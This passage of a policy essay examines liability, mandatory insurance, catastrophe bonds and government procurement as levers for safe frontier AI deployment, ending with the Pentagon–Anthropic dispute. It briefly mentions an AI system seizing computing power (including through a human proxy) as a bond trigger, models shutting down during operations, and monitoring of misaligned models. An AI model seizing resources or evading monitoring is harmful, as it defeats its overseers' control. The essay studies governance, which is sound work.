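California is asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, or about ten minutes' revenue for the illustrative $20 billion company. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. But a company can avoid penalties for misleading statements by promising less, without testing its models any more safely.

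The court order is therefore the most important remedy. It could require secure test environments and outside monitoring before anyone suffers a large loss, and it works even against a company that could never pay for a catastrophe.

OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That probably won't defeat the claims, but it raises a fair point about competition, because an order against OpenAI alone could slow it down while its rivals carry on. A separate suit addresses that concern by seeking an order against five companies. Four nonprofit groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, filed it in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law.

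California's case has barely begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta was still defending the decision to sue in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What legislators have tried

California nearly enacted a law for such cases. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have let the attorney general, but not private victims, sue for damages, including punitive damages.

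Under the bill, a court would have considered whether a developer's safety plan was better or worse than its competitors', but that comparison would not have decided the case. Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability, the court could have held the whole group responsible.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which focuses on transparency rather than liability. Ordinary tort law still applies in California, but victims have to rely on rules that courts developed for other dangers.

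The European Union also dropped a proposed law on liability for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing over harm caused by a company's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

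The revised Product Liability Directive keeps some of the same ideas. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove fault. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses or if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

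A company can normally avoid liability by showing that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Pointing to what competitors did isn't enough. But this defense could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

The directive also covers only some victims and losses. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data used only for professional purposes. Companies can't claim at all, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive.

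### The case against relying on liability

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that greater liability would do little to make many AI systems safer. Companies would buy insurance against it, so insurers would help decide which safeguards companies need, and insurers have done this badly for cybersecurity. Insurers lacked data because companies kept attacks secret. They assessed customers by questionnaire and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower a company's premium.

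The lawyers whom insurers brought in to oversee investigations after an attack made matters worse. Some did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims sued. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI companies to respond to liability in the same way, by reducing their legal exposure without reducing the danger. They therefore prefer laws like SB 53 that require companies to report risks and incidents.

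The warning about records is convincing. California's experience partly supports it, because the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. But the state's investigation also produced a figure of more than 80 incidents, when OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed 27. Counting a missing log against the company, as the hacking rule does, would also help.

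The argument about insurers is weaker for the largest companies. Alphabet can pay most claims itself, so it has a reason to prevent harm even if no insurer can measure its risk. Weil would set the liability rules in advance through legislation, because companies respond to the damages they expect to pay. Schwarcz and Wolff also concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards.

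How well liability works depends on the harm. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* supports making companies pay regardless of fault for physical injuries that are separate and insurable. Driverless car accidents fit that description because they are visible and frequent enough to produce good data, and a company can usually pay for each one. A single disaster that bankrupts the company does not fit it. For catastrophic risk, I would use liability mainly to uncover evidence and punish near misses, not to replace rules that apply before deployment.

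### Foreign deployers and published models

An American court can rule against a foreign deployer, but the damages are hard to collect if the deployer has no assets in the United States. A company could also move its riskiest work abroad to escape strict rules. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention has this purpose, but neither the United States nor China had ratified it by 2025. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, so foreign courts might not enforce Weil's charge for near misses even if both countries joined.

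The European directive deals with part of this problem. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative inside it. This works only if the importer or representative can pay. Governments that deploy AI themselves are harder still to hold liable, because they can often claim immunity. Weil also notes that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

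The publisher of an open-weight model may be easy to identify but hard to connect to the harm. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a biological weapon. The victims would have to show that the weapon depended on that model, but the terrorists would have run it on their own computers and could have destroyed the logs. Weil sees no prospect of a claim if the published model only helps rivals catch up and so pushes another company to take more risks. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

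Developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the threat of damages has to deter them beforehand. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposed holding developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes that follow from a release, whether they published the weights deliberately or lost them to theft. It also proposed requiring developers to insure against this liability, with severe criminal penalties for those who don't. An insurer would then have to assess the danger while the developer could still keep the weights private.

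## Requiring insurance

Compulsory insurance would bar a company from running a frontier model unless an insurer had promised to pay for harm up to a set amount. A deployer that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe can ignore most of a future judgment, but it would still have to pay the insurance premium every year, whether or not anything went wrong.

### From a distant judgment to a yearly bill

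A working scheme has six steps:

1. The law sets the amount of cover, the losses it must include and the kinds of insurer that may provide it.
2. The insurer assesses the deployer. It can examine the compute behind each model, the test results, the security and the number of users, and it can hire outside evaluators to attack the systems.
3. The insurer sets a premium and conditions, such as keeping monitoring switched on.
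4. The insurer monitors the deployer while the policy runs. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests that a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights or unexpectedly strong abilities should trigger a fresh assessment.
5. If the system causes harm, the insurer pays the victims up to the limit of the policy. The law should make it pay even if the deployer broke the conditions, and let it recover the money from the deployer.
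6. The insurer sets a new premium when the policy comes up for renewal, normally after a year.

In the two-firm example, a firm that drops its limits while its rival keeps them earns 14 instead of 10. If an insurer charges an unconstrained firm 5 more than a constrained one, the firm is left with 9, so it earns less by dropping its limits even without an accident or a successful lawsuit.

This works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart. Suppose it recognizes 90% of unconstrained firms and wrongly charges the higher premium to 5% of constrained ones. Breaking the rule then raises a firm's average premium by (0.90 − 0.05) × 5 = 4.25, which is just enough to make breaking it unprofitable. If the insurer recognizes only 70% of unconstrained firms, the increase is 3.25, and breaking the rule is profitable again.

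For the largest companies, a surcharge of that size is unrealistic. If safeguards lower the yearly chance of a full loss on a $2 billion policy from 5% to 1%, they save the insurer an average of $80 million a year in claims, so it has no reason to offer a much bigger discount. That is about a day and a half's revenue for the illustrative company that earns $20 billion a year. A gain as large as the one in the two-firm example, 40% of a constrained firm's earnings, would be worth $8 billion to that company.

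Refusing to sell a policy is a much stronger threat than charging more for it. A company that can't operate without insurance would lose all its revenue if it were refused cover, so an insurer's conditions may matter more than its price.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can also make a deployer less careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier example, monitoring that costs $10 million a year lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. A deployer with full cover at a fixed premium would save nothing by installing it. If the deployer had to pay the first $100 million of any loss, the monitoring would save it an average of $4 million a year, which is less than the monitoring costs. The monitoring pays for itself only if the deployer bears more than half the loss or gets a discount of more than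 $10 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Cristian Trout, who published it in December 2025, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He argues that insurers can reduce harm only where companies' incentives were poor to begin with, and he finds several such problems in frontier AI:

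- Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, so each company does too little. An insurer that covers most of the industry gains from fewer claims everywhere. American car insurers jointly fund crash tests for this reason.
- One company's disaster could turn the public against all of them, yet each would rather leave the cost of prevention to the others.
- Young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they have to think about such events.
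- Smaller developers are judgment-proof, though Trout thinks this problem matters less for the giants.

He is less hopeful about the race for market share, which is the main problem among competing deployers. If an insurer does nothing but charge a fair premium, a company that could have paid its own damages faces the same trade-off as before, because the premium replaces damages it already expected to pay. Insurers can impose a minimum level of safety, but companies would still be rewarded for reaching the market first.

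Insurers can also do harm. Where victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to hide evidence than to prevent harm, as some cyber insurers did. An insurer that covers the whole industry may even resist better safeguards, because courts would then expect more of every client. When insurers compete, one that pays to make a client safer can lose that client to a rival with a lower premium. Competing insurers also underprice new risks to win customers and collect data.

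Trout therefore expects the best results where liability is strict, a few companies hold large policies against catastrophes, and one specialized insurer covers them all. Evidence from pollution insurance fits this. Cover for frequent, small releases sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for those that score badly. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000, and later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers do badly with dangers they haven't considered. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge,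 and the attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion.

Cyber insurance is the main evidence against relying on insurers. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers never did. Their questionnaires could miss serious gaps, because a client could truthfully say that it required a second proof of identity at login even if it had forgotten to protect old accounts. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they raised premiums sharply.

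Premiums based mainly on revenue, as most cyber premiums were, would hardly affect the two-firm example. At 3% of revenue, a firm that breaks the rule alone would pay 0.12 more in premiums (0.42 instead of 0.30) but gain 4.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude premiums rise as a company deploys more AI, and so discourage it from expanding too fast. That may slow the industry, but it doesn't help a careful firm against a careless rival of the same size. His stronger reply is that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections. Cyber insurance has also been profitable in most years, which shows that premiums cover claims but not that clients have become safer.

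Frontier AI has a few large companies, like nuclear power, and its dangers change quickly, like those in cybersecurity. An insurer may be unable to price the risk that a model is misaligned, but it can check whether the monitoring is running or whether the deployed model is the one that passed the tests. An insurance regime should therefore rely more on yes-or-no conditions than on finely graded premiums.

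### Weak and strong mandates

The details of the law decide how much insurers have at stake. Trout contrasts two versions.

| Choice | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent harms | Named catastrophes that the insurer may not exclude |
| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
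| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a company's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers independent of the company |

The last row matters because large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. Money then moves from one part of the company to another, and no outsider checks the risk.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell the policy that the strong mandate requires. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of that amount each year, and he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. Even if the same rates applied, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A $200 million premium is 1% of revenue for the company with $20 billion in revenue but 40% for one with $500 million, so the required cover should rise with the scale of a developer's work.

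Weil accepts that an unaffordable premium may force a company to slow down or change direction, and thinks this is how the system should work. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse everyone because they don't understand the technology, the mandate becomes a ban on careful and careless companies alike. Trout would avoid this by encouraging developers to insure each other, under the threat that if they don't, the government will make insurers form a joint pool and sell the cover.

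### Insurers or hired auditors

Several American proposals rely instead on licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them, and Connecticut will start a voluntary pilot in July 2027.

Weil argues that an insurer would avoid the conflict of interest of an auditor hired by the developer, because an insurer that misjudges the risk either loses money on claims or charges too much and loses the client. The insurer could hire the same specialists that a verifier would, and they would then answer to a company with money at stake. The government would only have to set the required cover and make sure that insurers could pay, without judging AI models itself.

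Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure. If an AI system breaks into a stranger's network, its customers may suffer no harm, so they have less reason to demand a strict test.

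Developers would choose their own insurers, and could look for one that asked few questions. Weil answers that such an insurer would lose money, which is convincing for frequent losses but less so for rare ones. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges far too little still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then, the managers who sold the policy may have collected their bonuses and left.

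Weil answers the objection that insurers have no data on AI catastrophes by arguing that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Insurers charge more when they have little evidence, which would reward developers for being open about their systems. The history of nuclear insurance supports him, though reactor designs change much more slowly than frontier models.

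Weil concedes that an insurer could not pay for the most extreme catastrophes, and so has no more at stake in them than a hired auditor. He wants public oversight of these risks, and he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, also make catastrophes less likely. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, exposed failures that could lead to a disaster. But insurers would get no warning from claims for small losses if a model behaved well until it could do great harm.

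### What insurers sell today

Insurers are now reducing their exposure to AI. Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from general liability policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. (CSIS, a Washington think tank, had funding for the study from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers.)

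The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder might lose cover because of an accusation alone. The company behind the standard clauses confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has permission to use them but says it has no current plans to do so.

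Insurers worry most about many clients suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 10 claims, and the chance of more than 20 is under 0.2%. If all the clients use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve instead of about $20 million.

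A few specialists sell AI cover. Armilla offers each client up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

| | Amount | Compared with OpenAI's reported cover |
|---|---|---|
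| Largest specialist policy | $50 million | One sixth |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | Equal |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 5 times |
| NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, worldwide cost | $10 billion | 33 times |
| Most that commercial insurers might cover for one company | $20 billion | 67 times |
| Covid-19, estimated cost to the United States | $16 trillion | 53,000 times |

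In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning AI, and that cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about everyday mistakes by chatbots. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

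### Paying for losses that no insurer can carry

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance when private companies first considered building nuclear power plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, a plant's own insurance pays first, then all reactor operators share the next part of the loss, and the federal government serves as a backstop.

A July 2026 report by AIUC, with co-authors from insurers and AI companies, sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Suppose five developers share the pool equally and one of them causes $12 billion of harm. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, and all five developers pay $2.3 billion each to cover the rest. Each developer therefore has a reason to care whether its rivals are safe and to support inspecting them. But the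 company at fault pays only a fifth of the shared cost, so the others should be able to recover their payments from it if it survives.

CSIS points out that nuclear accidents are easier to define than AI accidents. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, whereas one faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different places. The law would have to specify in advance which losses count as one catastrophe and who decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

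A government guarantee can also create moral hazard if it costs companies little or nothing. The US program that backs terrorism insurance charges insurers only after an attack and at roughly flat rates, and Trout cites evidence that it has made them less careful. A similar program for AI should charge each developer in advance according to its risk, even if that risk can only be estimated crudely.

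Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. It would return any surplus to the developers, who could lend it engineers and pressure careless members. Federal law already exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules, though not boycotts. But a mutual with five members can't spread a large loss widely. Its members are also competitors who might agree on lenient standards or make it hard for newcomers to join. The mutual would need independent directors and a duty to insure any developer that met its published conditions.

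Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) explains how these could work for AI. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like a premium. If no catastrophe happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back. If one does, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

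Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, so the coupon would be 10–14%. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support about $350–500 million of bonds, not much more than OpenAI's reported cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

The bond also needs a trigger, an event that releases the money. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. One reader asked how such a trigger would treat resources held in the name of a person acting for the AI. The third option is to use total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about who was at fault but weakens each developer's reason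 to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides whether to release it.

They would also tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety rating. At the initial size, the effect would be tiny. If each developer had $100 million of bonds and a bad rating doubled its coupon from 10% to 20%, the $20 billion company would pay an extra $10 million a year, which is less than five hours' revenue.

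The main advantage of a bond is that the money is already there when a catastrophe happens. The members of an industry pool that collects afterward might be short of cash, because a major AI disaster would probably wreck their share prices. But a pool can reach tens of billions of dollars much sooner, so bonds make more sense as an addition to it than as a replacement.

### No insurance, no port

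Refusing an operator insurance can keep it out of business, as shipping shows. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Ports would not let these tankers unload, so no navy had to stop them. Owners stopped accepting the cargo, and Iran's oil exports plummeted, as CSIS recounts.

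Cloud companies, app stores and large customers could require AI deployers to carry insurance, as ports do with ships. Many businesses already refuse suppliers that can't prove they are insured, and they could ask AI deployers for the same proof. If enough of them did, a deployer that dropped its safety limits to attract customers, and lost its insurance as a result, would lose those customers too.

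The tanker sanctions worked because a small group of insurers covered most of the world's fleet and few ports would accept a substitute. Even so, Japan's government insured its own tankers in 2012 so that they could keep carrying Iranian oil. AI deployers might also turn to a state for insurance. In March 2026, China's government issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies so that companies would adopt them faster, and policies written for that purpose may include few safety requirements. Customers would therefore have to agree on which insurers to accept. They could not require insurance from a company or an army that runs a model on its own chips for its own use, because it doesn't need customers for the model.

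## Using purchasing power to reward safe deployment

Buyers can make safety limits a condition of sale, just as they can demand proof of insurance, and they don't need a new law to do so. Because suppliers agree to inspections in the contract, buyers can demand logs that a regulator might need special powers to see.

### From requirement to termination

The buyer first states the requirement in terms an inspector can check. "The supplier must deploy AI responsibly" is too vague to check, as it would be in a law, but the hacking rule, with its test and list of safeguards, could go into a contract as written. The buyer then names the evidence it will accept, preferably a report from an evaluator the buyer has assigned.

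The buyer then decides how safety counts in the award. Suppose price carries 80 points and safety 20. The cheapest bid gets all 80 price points, and a bid twice as expensive gets 40. A constrained firm bids $110 million and gets full marks for safety. Its unconstrained rival bids $100 million and gets 5 points for safety, so the constrained firm wins by 93 points to 85. If the rival cuts its bid to $80 million, the rival wins by 85 to 78. A low price can therefore outweigh poor safety, unless the buyer rejects every bid below a minimum safety standard and awards points only for safety above it.

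The contract should also give the buyer a right to audit, require the supplier to report incidents, and specify when the buyer may suspend or end the deal. The threat of suspension or termination works only if the buyer can manage without the supplier. When the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in March 2026, it gave its offices 180 days to remove them. A buyer that keeps a second supplier ready can act much faster.

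A company that lies to a US federal buyer can owe damages as well as lose the contract. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and whistleblowers receive a share. In 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold agencies systems with security flaws. If a court treated the whole price of a $100 million contract as the loss, a supplier that lied about its safeguards could owe $300 million, which is 300 times the largest fine for a first violation of California's SB 53. The reward for whistleblowers also raises the detection probability p.

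### A sample clause

A clause based on the hacking rule might read:

1. The supplier will keep the listed safeguards running on every model above the agreed capability threshold, for all its customers and its own staff.
2. Before delivery, the supplier will provide a test report from an evaluator chosen by the buyer, and the hash of the tested model.
3. The evaluator may inspect safeguard settings and logs without notice.
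4. The supplier will report within 72 hours if a safeguard is off for more than an hour, or if a model enters a system without permission.
5. If the supplier breaks a term or cannot produce a log, the buyer may suspend use and payment immediately.
6. If the supplier has not repaired the fault within 30 days, the buyer will end the contract, and the supplier will pay the cost of switching.

The evaluator can check delivery by comparing hashes. It can check the promise about other customers by opening an ordinary account under another name and trying the test tasks there. It has to read internal logs to check use by the supplier's own staff. If a safeguard was off on 5% of days, records for 60 randomly chosen days have a 95% chance of including at least one of those days.

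The first term is the most important and the hardest to obtain. Without it, a supplier could sell the government a protected version of a model and remove the limits for its other customers. But European procurement law requires conditions to relate to what the authority is buying, and doesn't allow demands about a supplier's general corporate policy. A European buyer would have to argue that an accident with the same model elsewhere could disrupt its own service. That argument is reasonable for a model that can break into networks, but a court might not accept it.

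### What a contract is worth

In the two-firm example, suppose a buyer offers a contract worth 3 to each constrained firm. A firm whose rival complies now earns 13 by keeping its limits and 14 by dropping them. The expected penalty p × L then only has to exceed 1 instead of 4. If p is 0.25, the necessary penalty L falls from 16 to 4.

The contract also helps a careful firm whose rival has already dropped its limits. The careful firm earns 2 + 3 = 5, more than the 4 it would earn by dropping its limits too.

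If both firms compete for a single contract, each has an even chance of winning, so the contract is worth 1.5 on average to a complying firm, and p × L has to exceed 2.5. The buyer may also fail to recognize an unconstrained firm. If it catches a lying firm only 25% of the time, the firm keeps the contract the other 75%. Lying is worth 16.25 before other penalties, compared with 13 for complying, so L has to exceed 13. Most of the benefit therefore depends on careful checks before the contract is awarded.

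Government contracts are small compared with the revenue of the biggest AI companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That is at most $100 million a year, or 0.5% of the illustrative company's $20 billion revenue. If the constrained firm's earnings of 10 in the example represent $20 billion, the contract is worth 0.05 and lowers the required p × L from 4 to 3.95.

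A contract worth 3 would have to bring that company $6 billion a year. American agencies spend somewhat more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so the company would need nearly 6% of that. Federal records don't give a clear figure for spending on frontier AI, partly because agencies often buy it through cloud companies and resellers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1. A company that sells at that price presumably wants the users, the reputation or later contracts. Losing those could hurt it, but losing the payment would not.

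Governments have more leverage over an AI company that also sells them other products. Google, for example, could lose cloud and office-software contracts if an agency made safe deployment a condition of all its purchases. Large private customers such as banks and hospitals, which already question suppliers about security, could add to the pressure by adopting the same condition.

### What governments ask for now

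The main American rules on government purchases of AI come from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to test AI systems before awarding a contract "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor the system's performance and risks. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see. The rules encourage, but do not require, agencies to make suppliers return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse.

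A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause any such use that doesn't meet minimum requirements, and must publish any waivers.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours and disclose within seven days any change that weakened safety guardrails. It would also have let the government test the system at any time with secret benchmarks and suspend its use until the supplier fixed any problems.

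These documents mix several aims, and few of their requirements restrain dangerous deployment.

| Aim | Example from the memorandum or draft clause | Effect on dangerous deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Tests before award, notice of weaker guardrails | Some, but only for the system the agency uses |
| Security | Keep government data separate, report security incidents | Protects the agency's data |
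| Price and competition | Portable data, clear prices | None directly, but makes it easier to drop a supplier |
| National origin | Use only American AI | None |
| Political neutrality | No responses that favor "ideological dogmas" | None |

The neutrality rule comes from a policy in the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA. The policy directed agencies to contract only with developers whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias". In the GSA draft, it was also the only requirement whose breach would have made a supplier pay for the removal of its system.

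Another part of the draft would have weakened safeguards. It would have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could apparently have stayed, but suppliers might have had to remove a separate filter that blocked the same requests.

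This demand responds to a real problem. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the access to suit the agency's work. That is a better solution than a general ban on refusals because it relaxes a safeguard for a known user with a good reason.

On June 17, GSA published a revised clause that focuses on government data in language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The clause was still a proposal in August, when suppliers submitted the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

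Europe's model clauses for public buyers of AI come closer to a safety contract. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in 2025. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, logs, human oversight, resistance to attack and the buyer's right to audit. The clauses are voluntary and apply only to the system being sold, not to how its developer runs other models.

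British guidance is also mostly advisory. The government's 2020 guidelines on AI procurement tell buyers to assess risks early, avoid systems they can't explain and plan for testing throughout a system's life. A 2024 policy note suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bids, but tells buyers not to score the answer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the American government used its purchasing power to punish Anthropic for keeping limits on how its AI model, Claude, could be used. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite these restrictions, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

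In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to comply. He said that if it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop them.

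The government then took three measures:

- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if the business had nothing to do with the military.
- The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from sensitive military systems.

The second measure greatly increased the government's leverage. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could have earned in a year from the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

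The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It said that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. It also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's own moral views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

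Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also showed that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this.

The courts have disagreed, partly because each considered a different law. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. A day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic in writing that they were "very close here" on a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was a saboteur.

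On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It found "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk in the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors used it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

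The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

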